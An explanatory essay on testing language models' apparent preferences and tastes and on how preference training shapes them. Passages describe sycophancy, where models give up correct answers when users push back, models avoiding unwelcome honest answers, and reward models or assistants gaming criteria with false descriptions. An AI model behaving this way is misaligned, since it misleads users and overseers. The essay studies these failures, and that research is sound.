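Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model has no leaning between two items, the chance that it picks the same one eight times in a row is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 1 in 128. Eight identical answers are good evidence of a leaning when only one pair is tested, but a tester who tries 200 pairs should expect one or two such runs by luck, even if the model has no leaning on any of them.

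A model can easily give consistent answers without having a judgment of its own. If it always picks the option listed first, it will give the same answer every time as long as the order stays the same. Repeating the same question also can't show whether a different question would change the ranking, as asking for a recommendation did in the film study.

### Changing the wording

Blumer and colleagues tested wordings that mean nearly the same thing, unlike "prefer" and "recommend". They had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions, such as "which do you favor?" and "which one speaks more to your sensibility?"

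They used these questions on 200 common American first names, 200 random numbers below 1,000 and 199 city names invented by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each item was in two pairs, which gave about 20,000 comparisons for each kind. The table shows how often five models made certain choices, excluding pairs in which neither item had the advantage.

| Choice | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
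|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Prime number over a non-prime | 64% | 60% | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| Name shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |

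All five models favored larger numbers, although nothing in the question made size relevant. They also favored names that start with a vowel, though Claude Haiku 4.5's 60% could be due to chance.

Some of these features occur together, so a raw percentage can mislead. For example, several names popular in 2020 start with a vowel. To separate the features, the researchers built pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible. Being more common among recent babies still raised a name's win rate by 25 to 36 percentage points. In these pairs, multiples of ten gained 31 to 35 points, although they had won only 37 to 52% of the original comparisons. They may have done badly at first because numbers ending in zero tend to have low digit sums, and the models generally preferred higher sums.

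Chance can also produce an apparent preference. To test for this, the researchers put the items in three random orders and treated each order as the true ranking of an imaginary judge. One of these judges chose names with more "bouba" (soft, rounded) sounds 58% of the time, and the real models did so 53 to 62% of the time. The three judges chose the larger number only 41 to 55% of the time. The evidence that models prefer bouba names, which gave the study its title, is therefore weaker than the evidence that they prefer larger numbers.

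The paraphrases changed the models' choices. "Which one would you put first?" made Gemini 2.5 Flash sort names alphabetically, which is understandable. "Please identify your preferred option" sometimes gave unusual results for no obvious reason. The models seemed to favour the first slot more when given a command than when asked a question.

Wording usually explained between 1 and 20% of the variation in results. The choice of items in the pair explained 3 to 43%, and most of the rest was random. Models differed a great deal, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear effect of wording on its choices of numbers or names. Testers therefore have to check each model, and should report both the average result and how many wordings support a leaning. A leaning towards shop A is more convincing if it appears in 48 of 50 wordings than if the same average comes from a very strong preference in half of them.

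### When the model also wrote the list

People often ask a model for ideas and then ask it to pick the best one, and these two steps can affect each other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash invented the city names, it worked through one theme after another. It listed Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell in a row, then a series of names based on nobility. Near the end, it listed 18 places from the computer game The Sims 4.

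When the model compared the names, it favoured some themes under almost every wording. Ancient cities, mythology and The Sims 4 did well, while medieval trades and chess did badly. List order also mattered. The Gemini models generally preferred themes that came later, and Gemini 3 Flash preferred the earlier names within a theme.

Suppose a founder asks a model for 50 company names and then for the best five. If the list includes several Greek gods and the model tends to favor mythological names, the top five may be mostly gods. The founder might read this as a judgment about their company, although the model would have picked gods for any company. Getting candidates from several sources would help, and so would asking the model for the best name in each theme.

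### Do the choices fit together?

One way to measure consistency is to find the order of the items that contradicts the fewest of the model's choices, and count those contradictions. Blumer and colleagues did this with an older set of comparisons. When they took the majority result across the 50 wordings for each pair, the best order contradicted 7% of the results for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers.

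The share of choices that contradicted the best order varied much more with a single wording. It was a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" but only 0.2% for "which one would you put first?", because the model answered the second question by sorting the numbers. A model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent by following a simple rule that has nothing to do with taste.

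Researchers usually treat contradictions in a model's choices as random errors around one underlying ranking, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven downloadable models. In one task, the models chose the funnier joke in every pair from a set of 50. They saw each pair in both orders and under four versions of the instructions, with random letters labeling the jokes.

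Suppose a model picks joke A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus independent random slips, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The researchers measured how far the models fell short of this rule, then simulated how far a single noisy ranking would fall short. Every model fell short by more than the simulation did, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

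They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings. Suppose it uses these two:

- 60% of the time: A, B, C
- 40% of the time: B, C, A

It then picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C always, and A over C 60% of the time. One noisy ranking can't produce this, because if A usually beats B and B always beats C, A should always beat C. Each ranking is consistent by itself, so the violation comes from mixing them. A mixture of three or more rankings can also produce loops, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as can happen when groups vote.

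To estimate the rankings, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model uses ranking k a share w_k of the time, and decides by coin toss in a share n_k of those cases, then

P(i beats j) = sum over k of w_k × [n_k / 2 + (1 − n_k) × s_ik / (s_ik + s_jk)]

Here s_ik is the strength of joke i in ranking k. The results include an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, and two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

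| Model | Effective number of joke rankings | Typical shortfall beyond one noisy ranking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64 (poor fit) | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49 (poor fit) | 5.8 |

Five of the seven models seem to use more than one ranking of jokes, but only three of these cases are clear, because the researchers warn that the fitting procedure didn't settle reliably for DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.6, are a problem for the theory. Their choices broke the one-ranking rule, yet the best fit gave them a single ranking, so something else must explain their contradictions.

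A good theory should also predict choices that weren't used to develop it. When the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs, using several rankings improved predictions most for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of atoms, and little or not at all for jokes. The study is therefore much better evidence against a single noisy ranking than for several senses of humour. The researchers also note that errors affecting several comparisons in the same way could look like extra rankings.

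A model can produce several rankings without having several tastes. On the factual question of which American city has more people, DeepSeek-R1 put Denver 3rd in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is actually 19th. The model was confused about Denver, and a model could be confused about a joke in the same way if it recognized the pun only some of the time.

Whatever the cause, a user sees only one answer, which may come from a ranking that the model uses only 40% of the time. An assistant can guard against this by comparing the options several times before it replies and telling the user if the results are split.

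Another test uses options that have an obvious order. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, such as a person feeling slightly, fairly or extremely happy for ten minutes. Models put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97.3% of the time. They then chose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator. A model should choose the happier versions over the alligator more often than the less happy ones, or at least as often.

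According to the researchers' summary of *Incoherent Values?*, the models did this only 59.5% of the time on average. Scores ranged from 80.1% for one setting of Claude Opus 4.6 to 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining. Letting models reason first generally helped. Some of the failures may be noise, because the alligator example used only 20 trials per version. If a model had a 50% chance of choosing each of two neighbouring versions over the alligator, the better version would still score lower about 44% of the time.

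The same test works for ramen. If a model prefers shop D with a twenty-minute queue to shop B, it should also prefer D with no queue to B. If it doesn't, its preference for D is hard to take seriously.

### Is it the model's own taste?

A model that ranks famous films consistently may only be repeating critics. One way to rule this out is to test it on things nobody has ranked, such as new poems or random numbers. New poems would be the better test because they give the model something to judge. A model that prefers 482 to 137 can't have copied that choice from a reviewer, but the preference looks more like a habit than a judgment.

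It also helps to compare different models. If they all make the same choice, that choice may reflect something they share, such as training text, rather than any one model's own taste.

In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models rank songs and music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. The video models were given 278 videos without sound, and the audio models were given 373 songs. Each model compared every pair of songs or videos by the same group in both orders, five times per order. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

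| | Videos | Songs |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | 28 | 6 |
| Kendall's W, by group | 0.47 to 0.77 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Average rank correlation between two models | 0.45 to 0.76 | −0.04 to 0.31 |

W depends on the number of rankings, so the raw figures aren't directly comparable. Six unrelated rankings, for example, give a W of about 1/6. The last row corrects for this with the formula (mW − 1) / (m − 1), where m is the number of model versions. After this correction, the models still show good agreement about videos and poor agreement about songs.

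The 28 video versions came from only a few model families, in different sizes and settings, so they aren't 28 independent opinions. But models from different families also agreed strongly. Their shared ranking correlated with first-week YouTube views at 0.66 for the group aespa and about 0.4 for TWICE and IVE. Only the aespa result was clearly more than chance. The models may have been picking up on expensive sets and polished editing, which viewers like too.

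A song's place in the audio ranking was almost unrelated to its video's place. The average correlation between an audio model and a video model was 0.06. This is reasonable, since a good song can have a dull video. TWICE's "YES or YES", for example, came first for sound and twentieth for its video.

The instructions limit what the study can show about the models' own taste, because a model that follows them well is applying somebody else's standards. The instructions required each model to act as an experienced critic and a devoted fan of the group, and listed the qualities to judge, such as choreography and camera work.

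Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found even stronger agreement on simpler questions. He asked 105 models 96 questions, such as to name a tree, a tool or a cheese, and put each question to a model up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When he asked the models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

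The models weren't just choosing common words. "Serendipity" was only the 113th most common of the 122 different words they gave. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 answers for vegetables were "carrot" and 4 answers were "potato".

People also tend to give typical examples, so Parikh compared the models with a published survey of American students. In 18 of the 20 categories he could compare, the models' answers were more concentrated. Their top answer took 69% on average, against 36% for the students' top answer. One of the exceptions was countries, where 66% of the students named their own. The comparison is rough because the survey dates from around 2004 and asked students to list as many examples as they could, but the gap is large.

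Models that avoided the most popular answer often agreed on the second most popular. Among condiments other than ketchup, mustard made up 91% of the answers. Asking for something unusual did not eliminate this agreement. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

A few models had stable habits of their own. Claude Fable 5 said "gouda" in all eight tries, while most models said "cheddar". Other models seemed original only because their answers varied more between tries. When Parikh reduced the randomness, those answers moved back towards the usual ones. Even stable habits may not last from one version to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more conventional answers overall than Fable 5, so a tester should name the exact version instead of describing "Claude's taste".

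A person asked to name a tree may say "oak" but prefer birches. The census shows that models share habits when any answer will do, but not that they would rank ten trees the same way.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked at longer answers. The study gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program scored how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

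Two answers can score above 0.8 for similarity even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored that high, because answers to one request share a topic and a format. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is hard to say whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

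The models' metaphors for time were less neatly divided than Jiang and colleagues suggested, but most answers still used the same one. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, with time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found many smaller groups as well, and weaving made up only 3.3% of a set of answers from the original researchers. The river appeared in 90% of that set, and in 80.5% of new answers from 15 more recent models.

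If three assistants all pick shop B, that is therefore weaker evidence than three friends picking it.

### Is the judgment any good?

A ramen ranking has no outcome that would prove it right. A ranking of research ideas is easier to check, because experts can rate the ideas and some of them later succeed or fail.

Early results were poor. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a study by Si and colleagues in which an AI system's rankings of research ideas agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so there was little consensus to match.

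Newer models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas written by AI systems, without knowing which system had written each one. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed less with the experts on whether an idea was sound, which was also where the experts agreed least with one another.

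In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge seemed to do better than the experts at comparing 10 pairs of AI-written research reports. Five experts judged each pair. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

A model can beat the experts in this way without having better taste. Suppose 70% of experts prefer report A. Two experts chosen at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random expert 70% of the time. These are almost exactly the figures in the study, so the model may just be good at predicting the majority view. That ability is useful for a consensus ranking, but it isn't evidence that the model has a judgment of its own.

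Experts' votes also have weaknesses. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected expert votes on research proposals written by models. When two systems had similar overall ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal 53 to 59% of the time. A longer proposal may be better because it contains more detail, but a model that learns to match these votes could also learn to reward padding.

Other tests found clear faults in model judges. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three older models with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. The models rated nearly everything as acceptable, including weak ideas that the experts rated harshly. Two of the models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36, a difference that the experts' ratings didn't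 support. This bias would favour AI ideas in a ranking that mixed them with human ones, whereas the leniency might not matter, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

Later results are a better test than agreement with current opinion, because a model can't pass by copying that opinion. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with research that people later published. Ideas that model judges rated as more novel tended to do worse. The judges favored ambitious, broadly stated ideas, while some modest technical ones anticipated real papers. The method is biased against ideas that nobody pursued, which get no credit even if they were excellent.

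Researchers can also train models directly on outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas would perform better in experiments. A model could forecast this well without having any view about which idea is more interesting.

Business ideas have outcomes too, but we usually see them only when somebody starts the business. If a model ranks a bakery last and the founder drops the idea, nobody finds out whether the model was wrong. A fair test needs ideas that people pursued regardless of how the model ranked them.

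For poems and jokes, readers' opinions may be the only thing to compare a model's judgments with. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Models' scores matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed, or where the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any two sets of scores correlate less when the items are nearly equal. Still, a model's success at telling good poems from bad ones is little evidence that it can choose between two good ones.

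The most informative cases are those where a model disagrees with the experts and later turns out to be right. A model that always agrees with them may be accurate, but it adds nothing to a consensus ranking.

### Should we call it a preference?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, and report finding them in 20 models. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences. They chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the aims of training didn't explain many of them.

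If a shopper regularly buys pears when apples cost the same, an economist would say the shopper prefers pears, without asking how pears make them feel. In this sense, a model that keeps choosing larger numbers prefers larger numbers. Calling this a preference is useful because it helps us predict the next choice.

One objection is that regular choices aren't enough to show that a model has a judgment of its own. A loaded die lands on six more often than on other numbers, but nobody thinks it prefers six. One possible reply is that a model's choice, unlike a die's roll, depends on what the options mean. That reply works for choices between tedious and creative tasks, but less well for Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of picking whichever name is listed first, which is about as regular as its preference for larger numbers.

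Critics also doubt that models are coherent enough to have a judgment of their own. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that models have values, which emerge as the models get larger. Ajayi and colleagues think that study overstated how coherent those values are, and designed their test in response. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving things like shutdown, oversight and leisure time, and varied how much was at stake. Someone who weighs a downside against a benefit should change their choice as the downside grows. The stakes had a clear effect on the choice in 23 of 48 combinations of model and subject, and in 15 the model switched its choice at some point in the range. A model that never switches may have no preference, or one too strong for these stakes to override.

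People fail such tests too. Order and wording affect human choices, and people who prefer A to B on Monday may choose B on Friday. If having preferences required perfect consistency, hardly anybody would have them. But there is usually other evidence of a person's preferences, such as having gone back to buy the same ramen again.

The disagreement is partly about how much the word implies. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave "as if" they had preference orderings, and make no claim about what happens inside them. Blumer and colleagues mostly write about preferences and biases, meaning only statistical tendencies. The Center for AI Safety, which also publishes models' favourite sports and Pokémon, describes its results as what AI systems value, which readers could easily take to mean that a model cares about Pokémon.

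A test result is clearer when the tester reports what they varied. "The model chose shop B in 46 of 50 wordings, whichever shop was listed first" describes a real tendency, whether or not we call it a preference. If the model chooses B only when B is listed first, it shouldn't tell a user that it prefers B.

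## How training shapes a model's taste, and how to train for the intended behaviour

If a model picks shop B in 46 wordings out of 50, something in its training produced that tendency, and for brands we have some idea what. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud computing. The models most often answered Nike when he told them to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when he asked them to recommend one.

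He put each question in four forms, which ask for progressively more of a judgment:

| Question | Categories where the most common answer changed | How often a model gave the brand it usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Can you recommend a brand? | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Can you recommend a brand? Which one would you pick? | 26 of 42 | 31% |

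With the last form, models picked Firefox instead of Chrome, Singapore Airlines instead of Delta, and DuckDuckGo instead of Google. The brands that models name are market leaders, while the ones they pick are mostly smaller and have a specialist following. The brand a model usually named still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists and came first in 60% of those. But the model then picked it only 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% we would expect from a random draw.

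Keen runners might also pick Brooks, so the choice isn't necessarily a mistake. But the models had no information about the user, so their picks can't reflect the user's taste, and they clearly don't follow sales. The picks must come from some group of enthusiasts whose opinions the models absorbed, or from trained preferences. Web access may not help, since in a spot check Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web for all 42 categories and never did.

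### When the picks change

To find out when models acquire these tastes, Parikh used three models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models already recommend these brands after pretraining. When he gave the earliest copy of Tulu 3 8B the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

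He then gave each copy the same short lists of brands and measured how likely it was to choose the brand the 102 models usually pick rather than the one they usually name.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimisation, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

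Supervised fine-tuning made little difference. The picks moved at preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning then left them about where they were.

Yet the preference data contain almost no brands. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs of answers for advice requests in the 26 categories where the pick differs from the name. The models' eventual pick appeared in the preferred answer in three pairs and in the rejected answer in one. Training on other subjects must have changed the models' recommendations.

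The same thing happened with sauces. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability that it would answer "pesto" was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimisation. Over the same stages, the probability of "ketchup" fell from 72% to 6%.

Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the judge models that decide which answers are better. He could test this properly only on Tulu 3, whose developers had GPT-4o rate answers from 22 models. Where GPT-4o and the pretrained Tulu favoured different brands, preference optimisation moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand (interval 2 to 14). This is weak support, because Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. GPT-4o also probably recommends much the same brands as other models, so any move towards the common picks would also look like a move towards GPT-4o's.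 Training two copies of a model with judges of very different tastes would be a better test.

The timing is also less certain than the table suggests. When OLMo 3 7B wrote out its picks, the picks hardly changed during preference optimisation and shifted only during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo 3.1 32B's direct recommendations had already shifted during supervised fine-tuning. All three models come from one lab and share much of their training recipe, so other developers' models may have come to recommend the same brands through a different process.

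### Sycophancy from neutral data

Researchers have traced another tendency, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, to preference data that seem unrelated to it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly and followed each with challenges such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimisation.

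A model wouldn't obviously learn this from the data. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which a user corrects a fact. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was labelled better in only 11% of cases, so if anything, these labels should discourage sycophancy.

The cause seems to be the choice of teacher models, which write the answers that another model learns from. In about half of the pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model switches to wrong answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Preference optimisation strengthens whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, apparently including traces of sycophancy that no reader would notice.

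A model trained only on the Qwen pairs switched to wrong answers 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, marking the smaller model's answers as better, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't reduce sycophancy, and about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. The researchers suggest using teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or drawing answers from a large pool of models. The official version of Tulu 3, which learned from such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic at this stage. When the researchers retrained it on answers from the two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

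The trained models were all small and the questions had correct answers, so a user who insists that their own poem is the best of three might sway a model more or less often than in these experiments.

These results also affect how we should read Parikh's brand study, which found no clear shift in OLMo's picks towards Qwen3-32B's favourite brands. If training passes on the differences between two teachers, a brand that both like equally would gain nothing, so the relevant brands are those that the larger Qwen model favours more than the smaller one does. The teachers could therefore still be responsible for OLMo's taste. A developer could check for such differences by comparing the teachers' rankings of films, foods and brands before training on their answers.

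### Why one score can't hold many tastes

Even a model trained only on people's choices would have a problem with taste, because people disagree and ordinary preference training gives each answer a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score means when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as who the raters are. They proved that, with enough comparisons of every pair, the scores rank the options by Borda count. Here that means how often each option beats the others across all raters combined, so with only two options, the one the majority prefers scores higher.

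Suppose 60% of raters like spicy food and 40% don't, and each compares a spicy noodle dish with a mild one. The spicy dish wins 60% of comparisons, but the trained model won't recommend it 60% of the time. If DPO fits the data exactly, it multiplies the odds of the model giving one answer rather than the other by

(wins / losses)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how far training can move the model. With a typical β of 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to recommend the dishes equally often would now recommend the spicy one 58 times for every mild one, or 98% of the time. It would offer spicy noodles to nearly every user, including those who dislike them.

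If the model knows nothing about a user, this can be a sensible guess. Always offering the spicy dish suits 60% of people, while offering it 60% of the time at random suits only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. It is a bad guess if the people who dislike spice dislike it intensely:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the 60% who like spice | 8 | 7 |
| Score from the 40% who don't | 2 | 7 |
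| Average | 5.6 | 7.0 |

A mild dish can have a higher average rating than a spicy one and lose 60% of comparisons with it, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which makes its advice slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

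The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average scores from comparisons alone, however many there are. The learned order matches the averages if raters' scores are spread around the average in the same way for every option. That might be roughly true when people rate how clearly an answer is written, but it isn't true when they rate how much they like chilli.

A single score also doesn't train the model to treat users differently. If the training data don't show which raters like spice, the model can't learn that "I can't eat chilli" should reverse its ranking. The most direct remedy is to add this information to the training examples.

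### Training on paired requests

For rankings, the missing information is often whose judgment to follow. A developer can write two answers about the same five ramen shops, one that puts the critics' favourite first and one that puts first the shop that suits this user's taste for light broth. The developer marks the first answer as better when the request is "What do critics think?" and the second as better when it is "Which would I like?" The model then has to use the request to do well, because always favouring the same shop would be right in only one of the two examples.

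Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, tried this with writing styles. A teacher model wrote, for example, a conventional film review and a fragmented, absurd one. The pair went into the training data twice, each time with an instruction describing a different style, and the review that matched the instruction counted as the better one. Gallego trained five models on 900 examples and checked how often their writing reached the intended level of a style, such as low or extremely high. Accuracy rose in all five, from 52–68% to 76–83%. The data covered only four sets of style criteria, and a judge model graded the writing.

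Training on paired requests is well suited to teaching a model to distinguish consensus, the user's taste and its own judgment, but it is still only a proposal. If the critics and the user always disagree in the training data, the model may learn that a personal ranking has to differ from the critics'. Some pairs should therefore have the same correct ranking for both requests. Other examples should leave unclear whose judgment the user wants, so that the model learns when to use a default and when to ask.

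Requests for the model's own favourite are harder to train for, because there is no outside source to check the answer against. If the developer writes a favourite into the training data, the model learns that preference. It may be better to accept any pick the model makes consistently, and mark an answer down only if the model pretends to have eaten a meal or copies the user's opinion.

The main risk is that the model learns to match keywords instead of working out which basis for ranking the user wants. It might give the critics' ranking whenever a request contains the word "critics", even if the request is "I never agree with critics, so what should I try?" Testers can detect this with requests that describe a basis in unusual words, or that mention one basis while asking for another.

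A model can also learn to recognise the right answer without learning to write it. In PairPref, the test of whether models know when a remembered taste applies, Lu and colleagues had models write answers to the pairs for which they had already chosen the right reply in both situations. The models still used the preference in both situations 72 to 92% of the time, though it applied in only one. A stricter instruction cut Claude Opus 5's wrong choices from 11.5% to 3.6%, but such instructions changed written answers less. Developers should therefore judge this training by the rankings a model writes, not by multiple-choice tests.

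### Reward models that follow a criterion or a person

In reinforcement learning, the reward model needs to know the basis too.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to take such information into account. In one of their examples, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economic benefits. Which is better depends on a stated criterion. Without the criterion, reward models chose correctly about half the time, as they should. With it, an existing model chose correctly 86.7% of the time, and training on thousands of similar pairs raised this to 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to be clear-cut, so real requests would be harder.

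*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from 10,794 comparisons that real users made between chatbots' answers to everyday and creative requests. Two annotators checked 50 of these and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. Ordinary reward models, including some that score well on tests with correct answers, predicted the users' choices less than 70% of the time. This isn't surprising if the choices depend on each user's taste.

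The researchers then trained reward models to judge answers by a stated criterion. One with 4 billion parameters chose the answer that fitted the criterion about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1. They used it to rank 12 AI models for people with different preferences. For people who want detailed analysis, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. For people who want concise answers, those two swapped places.

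The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, which means that roughly nine in ten pairs of items were in the opposite order in the second ranking. The reward model clearly responds to the criterion, but length is unusually easy to detect. GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both answers, so the 95% partly measures how well the reward model can match a description to the answer it describes. Jia and colleagues have used their reward models only to rank chatbots and propose training assistants with them as future work.

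A description of a person can replace the criterion. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make choices on behalf of five invented users, then guess each user's profile from a few of those choices. Their reward model used the guessed profile to predict the remaining choices:

| What the reward model had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No profile | 52.8% |
| Profile guessed from 2 choices | 63.7% |
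| Profile guessed from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile guessed from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Thirty-two choices were nearly as useful as the full description. But the same model invented the users, made their choices and guessed their profiles, and real people are less consistent than these simulated users. The results show that a short profile can guide many predictions, but they don't establish how many choices an assistant would need to see from a real user.

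A reward model may ignore the criterion it is given and rate answers by what most people like. Pitis and colleagues tested for this by asking for bad examples and stating that poor answers should get higher ratings. On one set of comparisons, a version of Llama 3 still wrongly gave the higher rating to the answer that would normally be better 86.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% for their own reward model. An assistant trained with a reward model that ignores criteria would rank the same shop first whatever users said they liked. Reversing the stated taste and checking whether the ranking changes would reveal the problem.

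The opposite failure is to reward descriptions that match the criterion even when they are false. If mentioning light broth earns a higher score, the assistant may start describing every shop's broth as light. Its rankings would appear to suit the user, so testers need to check its descriptions against the menus.

### Written principles

No set of examples can cover everything people want ranked, so a developer can also write down how the model should behave in general and train it on that description, as Anthropic does in character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the method that anyone can inspect.

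The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a humorous or a loving one. A teacher model was given the statements and answered a set of requests in character, while the model in training answered the same requests without the statements. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favour the teacher's answers. After that, the trained model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on this text.

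To measure the effect, the researchers told models to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge model identify it from the reply. They did this 25,000 times for each test and turned the results into a ranking of about 150 traits. The rankings of three different models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. The extra training on self-descriptions also made the characters more stable. When a conversation began with an ordinary assistant's reply, models with this training returned to their character more reliably than models trained with DPO alone.

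Written principles can therefore change which traits a model favours, at least in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The evidence is a little circular, because the model that wrote the in-character answers also judged the traits. The training mainly changed the manner of replies. A statement such as "I rank by the basis the user asked for, and I don't present my own pick as the critics'" might change how a model ranks restaurants, but that is still only a proposal.

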